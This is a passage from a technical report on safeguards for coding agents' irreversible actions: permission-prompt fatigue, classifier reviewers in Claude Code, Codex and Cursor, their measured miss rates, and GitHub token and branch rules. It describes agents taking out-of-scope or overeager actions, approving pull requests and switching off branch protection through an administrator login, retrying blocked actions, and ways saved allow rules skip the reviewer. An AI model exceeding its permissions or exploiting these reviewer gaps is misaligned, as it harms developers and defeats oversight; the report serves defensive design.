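A confirmation request can also go to someone who is away from the terminal. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, prototyped a hook that sent each pending action to a small model. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the hook approved the routine 90% automatically and sent anything sensitive to Slack for a person to review. However, a request to approve a merge may reach that person in a meeting, when they are least likely to open the pull request.

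### How carefully people answer

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

High approval rates alone don't show carelessness. The comparison with plans offers some evidence of it, but the two cases differ. People ordinarily reject a plan to ask for a better one, and they rarely have that reason to reject a command like `npm test`.

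A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the planted command, while Claude Code's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts.

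With this many testers, chance would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the figure applies to developers' real work, because the testers were in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Developers might well be more careful with a command that would delete their own company's database. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the product would replace manual prompts by default.

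One difference points the other way. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an unwanted merge looks exactly like a wanted one. A developer who sees `gh pr merge 412` has to open the pull request to find out that it includes a migration. So 13.6% could be too low or too high for merges, and nobody has published a measurement for them.

Independent evidence from code review also suggests that attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period. The study interprets this as habit under a growing workload. Reviewers may also have learned, correctly,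 that the agents' work was usually fine, and the counts can't fully separate the two explanations.

Reviewing code and approving an action are different tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied them separately, so little is known about whether a careful code reviewer is also careful with permission prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. This gives some reason to expect more care over a merge than over a log search, as long as the prompt shows the consequences.

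### When a merge prompt pays for itself

Suppose a team merges 200 pull requests a month, and 0.5% of those merges (one a month) are unwanted and cost $2,000 each to fix. Suppose also that answering a confirmation prompt takes 30 seconds of a developer's time, at $100 an hour.

The prompts then take 100 minutes a month and cost about 167 dollars. Rearranging the earlier condition for a worthwhile prompt gives the share of unwanted merges that the person has to catch:

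break-even catch rate = cost of one prompt / (share unwanted × loss per unwanted merge)

= 0.83 / (0.005 × 2,000) ≈ 8.3%

The number of merges cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a small team and a large one. Of the three rates from Anthropic's experiment, only the lowest falls below it:

| Catch rate | Loss avoided per month | Cost of prompts | Net result |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
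| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $100 | $167 | −$67 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $272 | $167 | +$105 |
| 17% (early in a session) | $340 | $167 | +$173 |

These are small sums for a company, and the size of the loss matters more than the exact catch rate. If an unwanted merge costs 20,000 dollars because it deploys to customers, prompts save more than they cost at any catch rate above 0.8%, so even an inattentive person is worth asking. If it costs 200 dollars because nothing deploys and a revert fixes it, the person would have to catch 83% of unwanted merges for the prompts to break even, and the team should probably skip them.

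Spending longer on each prompt can also be worthwhile if the person uses the time to read the pull request. At two minutes each, the prompts cost 667 dollars a month. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 50%, which is a guess, the prompts avoid 1,000 dollars of losses, for a net gain of 333 dollars, more than any row in the table.

The same developer's rate might be 5% or 17%, depending on how many other prompts come first. Two hundred merges a month is about ten per working day. If Claude Code asks only about merges and similar actions, no developer will see close to 50 prompts in a session. If it also asks about every log search and test run, a merge prompt may be the sixtieth that afternoon. Keeping harmless commands under the `allow` setting could therefore improve developers' answers to the remaining prompts.

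That is plausible, but one experiment gives a reason not to assume it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided separately whether to approve each action. Others first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

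The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants with rules blocked a share of the unrequested actions that was 20.1 percentage points lower. Yan's counts imply that they blocked about 40%, compared with about 60% for people who decided case by case. Participants chose ask for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so careless allow rules weren't the main reason for the lower rate.

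Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this experiment doesn't test what happens after fifty. It does show that people don't necessarily read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. The catch rates were much higher than in Anthropic's study, perhaps because more than a third of the actions were unrequested and participants had practised judging examples. On the hypothetical team, a developer would approve about 199 good merges for every bad one, and could get into the habit of approving even if asked only about merges.

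### What a merge prompt should show

For a shell command, Claude Code's prompt shows a short description, the command and a notice that it needs approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products similarly show a raw command on one line. Products tend to show more detail only for plans and for file edits, where the person sees the changed lines.

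*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts push people toward always allowing. The paper examined 290 reports and found that approvals that didn't show a command's effects contributed to 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

For the invoice fix, a more useful prompt might look like this:

```text
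Merge pull request 412 into main?

Change      Fix invoice date: 3 files and 1 database migration
Commit      9f3c2ab, pushed at 13:50
Checks      "test" still running on this commit
Approval    Given at 13:40, for an earlier commit
Effect      Deploys to customers; publishes the npm package
Undo        Revert restores the code, not the database
```

The title helps the developer distinguish 412 from 421. The developer can see from the commit, the check and the approval that nobody has reviewed or fully tested the version about to merge, and from the target branch and the effect whether a mistake would reach customers. The last line follows Salerno and colleagues' recommendation that permission systems make reversibility clearer.

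Most of these facts are on GitHub, where a hook or a small script can fetch them. They should come from there rather than from the agent, which may be wrong about whether the tests have passed. Anthropic withholds the agent's descriptions from its classifier for a similar reason, so that a persuasive account can't influence the decision. What gets deployed is harder to look up automatically, so somebody on the team has to write it down and keep it current.

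Approval should then cover only one merge of that pull request at that commit. Suppose the prompt appears at 14:00, the developer answers at 14:20, and another agent has pushed a commit in between. An ordinary `gh pr merge 412` would merge the new commit, which the developer has never seen. GitHub's command-line program has a `--match-head-commit` option that makes the merge fail if the latest commit isn't the one named. A hook could block any merge command that lacks this option.

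A person's approval of one merge is weak evidence that they would approve the next. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. For merges, that is a good argument against offering a "don't ask again" option at all.

A "no" can also be ambiguous. The developer may mean "not until the tests finish" or "this fix is wrong, start over". In Claude Code, pressing Tab on either "yes" or "no" opens a comment field. According to Anthropic, Claude receives a comment on a "no" as the reason and keeps working, but in the main conversation a "no" without a comment stops the turn.

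### Lessons from irreversible payments

The same problem is more severe for software that moves digital currency, because nobody can revert a completed transfer on a public ledger. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a working system in which agents make such transfers. The agent first calls the transfer tool with `confirm=false` and receives a preview of the source, destination, amount and fees. Only a second call, with `confirm=true` and the same details, releases the key that signs the transfer.

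Yin calls the goal execution fidelity. If τ is the transfer in the preview, then

what actually happens ∈ {∅, {τ}}

The condition means that either nothing happens or the transfer happens once, exactly as previewed. It doesn't guarantee that τ is what the user wanted, and Yin argues that no software layer can. The person only has to compare one short preview with what they intended. If the balance no longer covers the transfer when it is due to run, the system refuses it and doesn't adjust the amount. The equivalent for a merge is to refuse if the head commit has moved since the preview.

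Yin proves that the system meets this condition, assuming the code is correct. For a while, the code had a bug. Some clients sent the confirmation value as the text `"false"` instead of the Boolean value false. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the tool accepted unconfirmed calls as confirmed. A team that builds its own merge prompt should test that "no", an empty answer and a malformed answer all stop the merge, and should accept only one exact form of "yes".

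In the other failure, on 30 April 2026, an agent on a daily schedule exchanged 400 USDT for bitcoin instead of the intended 200. USDT is a digital token worth about a dollar. The tool had reported that the first exchange failed, so the agent tried again, but both attempts had gone through, three minutes apart.

Yin had already fixed the tool after an earlier near-miss, but the agent still treated the reported failure as final. The same week, Yin added a rule that the agent may not repeat an irreversible step until it has checked the ledger and found no record of the first attempt. The tool also has to report "uncertain" instead of "failed" when it can't confirm the outcome within about 12 seconds. Such caution makes the agent somewhat less autonomous, and 28 of the 87 scheduled runs of this type over the system's lifetime ended with the agent handing the matter to a person.

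If a connection drops after a coding agent sends a command, the agent may not know whether the command succeeded. Repeating a merge is usually harmless because GitHub won't merge the same pull request twice, but repeating a comment that triggers a deployment may start a second one. If `npm publish` returns an error after the upload has succeeded, an agent might raise the version number and publish again, leaving two public releases when the developer approved only one. Approval for the first attempt shouldn't cover a second, so the agent should check the registry for the release and ask again if it is missing.

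Yin acknowledges that the protection is weaker when nobody is present, because the system then checks only whether the agent's credential permits that type of action. An agent permitted to make transfers would pass the check even if it turned "send one unit" into a transfer of ten. Similarly, a credential that permits merging doesn't show whether the developer meant 412 or 421.

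## Letting a second model review the action

Somebody has to be present to answer a permission prompt, and people's answers get worse as the prompts add up. A model reviewer is available at any hour, and in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the reviewer's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. But a reviewer often lacks the facts it needs to judge a merge, and a saved rule can keep the merge from reaching the reviewer.

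### How Claude Code decides in auto mode

Suppose the developer in the invoice case has no saved rules and works in auto mode. The agent reads some files, edits the faulty line, runs the tests and writes `gh pr merge 412`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes each call through the same steps:

1. It checks the saved deny, ask and allow rules. If one matches, that normally settles the matter.
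2. It approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, apart from certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule that matched.

The reading and editing are allowed at step 2. The test run and the merge go to the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

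The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast check that outputs only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Any action it flags goes to a slower check, where the model reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the fast check, so Claude Code spends the extra time only on the flagged ones.

Both checks receive the user's messages, the project's instructions file `CLAUDE.md` and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations. It also leaves out the output of the agent's commands, because a prompt injection would arrive there. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

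Without the output of earlier commands, the classifier may often be unable to tell an approved pull request from an unapproved one, which is a problem for the default rule against unapproved merges. The merge command itself doesn't show whether anyone has approved the pull request. If the agent ran `gh pr view 412` beforehand, the answer is in output that the classifier doesn't receive. Anthropic describes the same gap in checking whether a repository is public. The classifier doesn't receive the output of `gh repo view`, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the user's own message.

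A team can fill this gap with a hook that runs after a tool call and attaches a note for the classifier. For example, the hook could look up a pull request's approvals whenever the agent views it. At Bashi AI, this hook would still have attributed the agents' approvals to Manji, because GitHub recorded them that way.

Anthropic's description of the inputs covers the checks that Claude Code itself requests. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks actions as part of the agent's own model requests, and it may have more information available.

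After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. The person can also open a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such runs instead. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

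### Saved rules come before the classifier

In the original invoice case, the saved rule `Bash(gh pr merge *)` matches at step 1, so by the documented order the merge runs without the classifier checking for human approval. Even the broader rule `Bash(gh pr *)` seems narrow enough that auto mode would keep it.

This is an inference from the documentation, which gives `Bash(npm test)` as its example of a narrow rule, but the current configuration page supports it fairly directly. Anthropic warns there that a narrow shell rule can "let a destructive argument through without the classifier seeing it", and none of the documented exceptions is specific to merging.

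As a result, a developer who never saved a rule gets more protection than one who clicked "don't ask again" once. That click may date from before auto mode existed, in which case the developer agreed only to skip a prompt, but after the switch to auto mode the same rule also skips the second model's review.

A setting called `autoMode.classifyAllShell` closes most of the gap. It suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on, so the classifier reviews them all, at the price of a short wait for each. It doesn't affect rules for MCP tools. The table shows what the documentation implies for two ways of merging, with the sandbox off:

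| Saved rules in auto mode | `gh pr merge 412` | Merge through GitHub's MCP server |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | Classifier decides | Classifier decides |
| Allow rules for both | Runs | Runs |
| Allow rules for both, `classifyAllShell` on | Classifier decides | Runs |
| Ask rules for both | Prompt | Prompt |

A developer who wants fewer blocks without skipping the review can write a plain-English exception for the classifier under `autoMode.allow`, such as "Merging into the help-pages repository is fine once a colleague has approved, because nothing deploys from it". A command pattern can't express that condition. The classifier still reviews the merge, but it may lack the evidence to judge whether the condition holds.

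A developer who adds a block rule under `soft_deny` but omits the entry `"$defaults"` replaces all the built-in rules in that list, including those against force pushes and production deployments.

### How the classifier reads consent

Nothing the user writes in the conversation can clear an unconditional block. The built-in one covers sending data to outside destinations. The user can clear most other blocks, apparently including the one on unapproved merges, by explicitly asking for the action.

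As with a forced push, Anthropic requires the request to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. So "you can merge" probably wouldn't clear a block on pull request 412. "Merge 412 even though nobody has reviewed it" should, but normally only for that one merge.

A boundary such as "don't merge until I've looked at the migration" stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message. The agent can't lift it by concluding that the condition has been met.

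The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so it can miss a boundary that was lost when Claude Code shortened a long session, and it may then allow the merge. An approval could presumably be lost in the same way, but that would only cause an unnecessary block.

A boundary that should last belongs in a deny rule, or at least in `CLAUDE.md`. The classifier also reads that file, so it can block a merge that the agent attempts despite the line "never merge", unless the merge matches an allow rule.

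### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

When a Codex agent asks to do something its sandbox doesn't permit, such as reaching GitHub, Auto-review has a second Codex agent decide instead of a person. The second agent receives more than Claude Code's classifier does, including command output and the first agent's visible messages, and it can also run its own read-only checks. It could therefore find out that nobody has approved pull request 412. But command output can also contain text from strangers, which Anthropic chose to keep away from its classifier.

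After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. It stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse again.

A merge that matches a saved prefix rule also skips this reviewer. OpenAI warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard", and even a narrow rule for merging would remove that boundary for merges.

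Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files in the project before it decides, since a command like `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. It too comes after the allow list and the sandbox. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. After a block, the agent can often continue another way, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

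### How often reviewers are wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of their own reviewers. Two academic groups tested the products independently: Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They used 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, many with deliberately vague requests.

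| What the reviewer judged | Run by | Cases | Errors |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Ordinary actions, Claude Code, March | Anthropic | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Real overeager actions, Claude Code, March | Anthropic | 52 | 17% missed |
| Planted dangerous commands, Claude Code, August | Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Synthetic overeager actions, Codex, April | OpenAI | Not given | 9.7% missed |
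| Out-of-scope actions, Claude Code, April | Ji and colleagues | Some of 253 | 81% missed |
| Out-of-scope actions, Claude Code, November | Yang and colleagues | 24 | 54% missed |
| Out-of-scope actions, Codex, November | Yang and colleagues | 84 | 93% missed |

The results in this table are not directly comparable, because the cases differ so much. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous and so presumably easier to catch. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of cases that the company had constructed itself, covering unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations.

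The independent tests posed a harder problem, so their results are less alarming than they look. In Yang and colleagues' tests of three products, the agents attempted 143 out-of-scope actions. For 132 of these, neither the user's request nor any earlier output contained the rule that made the action wrong. For example, an agent might delete another person's old files when the user had never said "only mine". A human reviewer with the same information would probably have missed many of these too. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different workload.

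Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change. On the same recorded actions, the three products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the products also wrongly blocked actions less often. In 384 complete reruns with the added sentence, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so a developer's own instructions would be less complete. Still, teams often don't write down who may merge and when, and doing so takes almost no effort.

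Some errors remained even when the reviewer had access to the rule. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of them anyway, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility. It might approve a poorly authorized merge for the same reason, since GitHub offers a Revert button.

Job cancellations are even closer to the merge problem, because the command may contain only an identification number, which gives a reviewer as little information as the 412 in the merge example. In a common test procedure with nine models, reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations even with the rule stated. They missed 4% when they also received the earlier command output.

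A command's text also doesn't always show what the command will do. `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the project's Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and then checks what changed. It was tested in Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. On tasks where a routine command had a harmful effect, the share that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both the classifier and the new reviewer ran on an OpenAI model, so the figures compare the two designs and don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

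Nobody can try out a merge this way, because restoring a copy of the workspace doesn't undo anything on GitHub. For external actions, the reviewer has to look up the likely effects, which a well-designed prompt would show a person.

### What the companies' own figures leave out

Anthropic's fast check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, so more than half of the final misses were actions that the fast check had flagged and the slower one cleared. That is a sensible trade for editing and testing, but a team might prefer the false alarms for merges into a branch that deploys.

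Even if the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are unauthorized. At Anthropic's error rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. A developer who keeps seeing mistaken blocks may want to stop them for good, and Anthropic suggests adding an allow rule for a command that should run without review. That is reasonable for a test command, but an allow rule for `gh pr merge` recreates the invoice case.

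OpenAI's figures on ordinary use have a similar limit. In a snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues call illustrative, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The snapshot shows how seldom Auto-review interrupts people, but not whether the seven denials were right or how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

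Anthropic also compared real auto mode and manual approval sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions. The difference held at every severity level, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary session goes wrong.

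The experiment with planted commands is the better comparison, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having a tired or inattentive person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic said in its March article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

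### Different verdicts on the same action

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison raised a more basic objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published the day auto mode appeared. He was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature", so the same input can get a different answer next time. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

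Later measurements confirm this variability. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's classifier the same 24 out-of-scope actions on three occasions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases where Cursor's reviewer gave inconsistent decisions, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, and treated them as a sign that the instructions were too vague. Clearer instructions can therefore reduce the problem, but a team can't assume that a reviewer that blocks a merge in one test will block the same merge next month.

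Variation in a reviewer's decisions matters most when an agent retries a blocked action. If a reviewer had a 17% chance of approving an unwanted merge at each attempt, independently of the last, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that blocks a merge for a good reason will usually block it again, but the calculation shows why Claude Code and Codex both step in after three refusals in a row.

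Consistency alone doesn't make a rule safe. `Bash(gh pr merge *)` is deterministic, but it allows every merge, including the wrong ones. Willison wants a fixed limit that prevents the harm, and neither company claims that its reviewer is one. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". OpenAI calls Auto-review "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to become one.

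By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it had still missed 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic had by then also published a commissioned test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in auto mode. Its latest models had resisted nearly as well without the classifier, with an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeding, so most of that protection apparently came from the agent's own model. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and resolved to work on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

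## Limiting the agent's credentials and the repository's rules

GitHub can enforce the fixed limit that Willison wants for merges. An agent can merge with `gh pr merge 412`, a direct call to GitHub's API or an MCP tool, and a harness needs a separate rule for each. GitHub receives essentially the same request every time: a request from an account to add commits to `main`. If that account isn't allowed to add them, the merge fails regardless of how the agent worded the command or which rules the developer has saved. For example, GitHub returns a 403 error to an app that lacks the necessary permission.

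Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, which means an account gets only the access its task needs. A related practice replaces permanent access with short-lived access. For example, an engineer who has to repair a database requests administrator rights, which expire automatically after an hour.

A saved allow rule has no expiry date. GitHub's "classic" access tokens could also last forever, and they could reach every repository their owner could. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens that expired and covered only selected repositories and permissions. An expiry date helps if a token leaks or a project ends, but the token still allows every merge before that date.

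### What a token can and can't separate

The table shows which permission a fine-grained token needs for each step of the invoice fix. The permissions come from GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests* and, for administration, from an independent list, *Fine-grained repository permissions*.

| Action | Permission |
| :--- | :--- |
| Read a pull request | "Pull requests", read |
| Push to a branch | "Contents", write |
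| Open a pull request | "Pull requests", write |
| Submit a review, including an approval | "Pull requests", write |
| Merge | "Contents", write |
| Change the repository's rules or who has access | "Administration", write |

A useful agent has to push its branch and open a pull request. GitHub uses one permission for both pushing and merging, and another for both opening pull requests and approving colleagues' pull requests. A token that lets the agent do its work therefore also lets it merge and approve. To prevent the invoice merge, the team also needs rules on the branch.

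A team can leave the "Administration" permission out of an agent's token without hindering the agent's work. At Bashi AI, agent sessions turned off branch protection through a login with administrator rights, which they could not have done with a token that lacked this permission. Leaving out "Workflows" as well keeps the agent from editing the repository's scripted jobs.

Fine-grained tokens don't yet work everywhere. *Managing your personal access tokens* lists GitHub's package registry among the features they don't support, so an agent that publishes there may still need a classic token with much broader access.

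### A separate identity for the agent

A fine-grained personal token still acts as the person who created it, so the pull request's page would still name the developer. To give the agent its own name, a team can register a GitHub App, an account for software with its own permissions. GitHub then records the app as the author, reviewer or merger. Manji mentions another project that moved its agent to a separate app in October 2026 after finding the same problem as Bashi AI.

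Giving the agent a separate identity makes the record clearer, but it doesn't stop the agent from approving pull requests, because the permission to open them also allows reviewing them. A separate identity can also weaken a rule that a second person must approve each change. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a developer can't approve one that the agent opened with the developer's login. If the agent opens it as an app instead, the developer who prompted the change can approve it, and that approval counts as the second person's.

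GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent, Copilot. If a developer asks Copilot for a change, that developer's approval doesn't count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The documented rules include no such option for a team's own app. A team that wants two people to review each change could require two approvals instead. A draft of SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains that Manji cites, likewise calls for two trusted people to agree to changes on protected branches.

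### Rules on the branch

A ruleset is a named list of rules for all branches that match a pattern. Several rulesets can cover the same branch, and if they conflict, the strictest version of each rule applies (GitHub, *About rulesets*). The next table describes the rules that matter most for agents, based mainly on GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

| Rule on `main` | Failure it stops | What it leaves open |
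| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Require a pull request | A direct push, which Claude Code's classifier allows by default | An unreviewed merge, if the required number of approvals is zero |
| Require a code owner's approval | A merge that only an agent has approved, if all owners are people | An agent using an owner's login; files with no owner |
| Dismiss stale approvals | A commit added after approval | A second approval given without reading |
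| Require someone else to approve the latest push | One account pushing a change and then approving it | Two accounts that agents both use |
| Require a check from a named app | An agent reporting a test as passed | Weak tests, or tests that the pull request itself changes |
| Require a merge queue | Changes that pass separately but fail together | A merge that no person decided on |
| Restrict updates | Any push or merge by an account not on a list | Agents using a listed person's login |
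| Block force pushes and deletions | Lost commits | Branches outside the pattern |

None of these rules can require that the approver is human. As a substitute, Manji proposes a `CODEOWNERS` file that lists only people. This file assigns owners to parts of the repository, and GitHub can require an owner's approval for any change to their files. An agent could still submit reviews, but they wouldn't satisfy this rule. Neither would approvals from GitHub's Copilot reviewer, which can count toward the ordinary approval requirement if a team turns that on (GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026)).

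The `CODEOWNERS` file is easy to get wrong. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, one owner's approval is enough, even if the file lists several. Anyone with write access, including the agent's app, can approve a change to a file without an owner. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named account doesn't exist or can't write to the repository, so a typo or a colleague's departure can leave files without an owner. The `CODEOWNERS` file needs an owner too, or the agent could propose a change to it that another agent approves.

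The rule about the latest push covers a narrower case. Suppose a colleague opens a pull request, and an agent uses the developer's login to add a commit and then approve the result. GitHub would normally count this approval because the developer didn't open the pull request, but it wouldn't with the rule on. The rule leaves older approvals in force, so GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals if a team worries about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request.

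The lead's account had also made the last push in some of the 71 agent-approved merges at Bashi AI, when it updated the branch from `main`. Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub counts such an update as a push that somebody else must approve.

Two defaults let agents do more than a team might expect. Anyone with write access can set the result of any required check, so an agent using a developer's login could mark `test` as passed without running it. A team can prevent this by naming one app as the only accepted source of the check's result. Anyone with write access can also dismiss a colleague's review requesting changes, unless the team restricts who can.

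A merge queue tests each pull request together with the changes ahead of it, and it also changes what the merge command does. GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* explains that `gh pr merge` adds the pull request to the queue if the required checks have passed, and otherwise turns on automatic merging. A command that would have failed can therefore take effect later, when the last condition is met. If that condition is a colleague's approval, the colleague may not realize that approving will also merge the change. The command-line program can't remove a pull request from the queue, so that has to be done on GitHub's website.

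### Who may merge, and who may change the rules

Approval rules don't stop an agent from merging an approved pull request at the wrong time. An agent could merge the invoice fix after a colleague approved it but before the accounting team was ready for the new dates.

GitHub's "Restrict updates" rule can stop agents from merging, because GitHub treats a merge as a push to the target branch. Only accounts on the ruleset's bypass list can then change `main`, so the team should put people on that list and leave agents off. A bypass normally lifts every rule in its ruleset, so the team should give this rule its own ruleset and keep the approval rules in another one with an empty bypass list. People can then merge, but only with an approval. This follows from GitHub's description of how rulesets combine, so a team should try it on a test repository first.

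GitHub offers two ways to bypass a ruleset. With an ordinary bypass, a person has to override the rule deliberately, and the override stands out in the audit log. An exemption, which GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced for trusted automation, skips the rules silently. An exemption suits the ruleset about who may merge, because people would otherwise have to override a rule for every merge. Exempting an agent from the approval rules would be a bad idea, because it would remove both the limit on the agent and most of the evidence that the rules had been skipped.

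Bypass lists also need occasional cleanup. In 2025, GitHub let teams exempt Copilot's agent from rules it couldn't meet, such as a requirement to sign commits (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). The agent has signed its commits since April 2026 (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), so teams that exempted it for that reason can remove the exemption.

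On GitHub, only administrators and people with a special custom role can edit these rules. An agent with an administrator's login can suspend any of them, so removing administrator rights from every account that agents use is probably more urgent than adding another rule.

### Designs that separate proposing from writing

Some products go further and never give the model a credential that can change `main`. The model proposes a change, and another program or a person carries it out.

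GitHub restricts its Copilot cloud agent in ways that an allow rule on the developer's machine can't change. According to GitHub, the agent can push to only one branch, and it can't run `git push` itself, since the surrounding system performs the push. It can't approve a pull request, merge one or mark its own draft as ready for review. GitHub doesn't show it comments from people without write access, which makes prompt injection by strangers harder. The agent also can't reach other repositories, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*.

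By default, scripted jobs don't run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access clicks a button. This pause matters even for a test run, because the tests execute code that the agent has just written, and that code can use any deployment key the job holds. An administrator can switch the pause off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

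GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) announced in February, run agents as scripted jobs in the repository. The agent requests writes to GitHub, and a separate step performs only the kinds that the team has approved in advance. A team could allow such an agent to comment and open pull requests but not to merge. The team still consents in advance, but only to specific kinds of action, and the agent doesn't hold the credential needed to perform them.

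GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which leaves out tools such as `merge_pull_request`. In the example settings file, the entry `mcp__github__*` would then cover only tools that read. But the mode doesn't affect the shell, so an agent with access to `gh` and the developer's login could still merge.

npm now allows the same separation for packages, where mistakes are hardest to undo. In autumn 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, added a "stage only" option for access tokens. An automated job with such a token can upload a new version for review but can't publish it. An agent that raises the version number and tries again after an error would then leave two proposals instead of two public releases.

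A sandbox without network access blocks every external action, provided the agent stays inside it. Codex's default sandbox blocks the network and makes the folder where Git stores its history read-only, so even a local commit has to run outside the sandbox. In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, but OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts.

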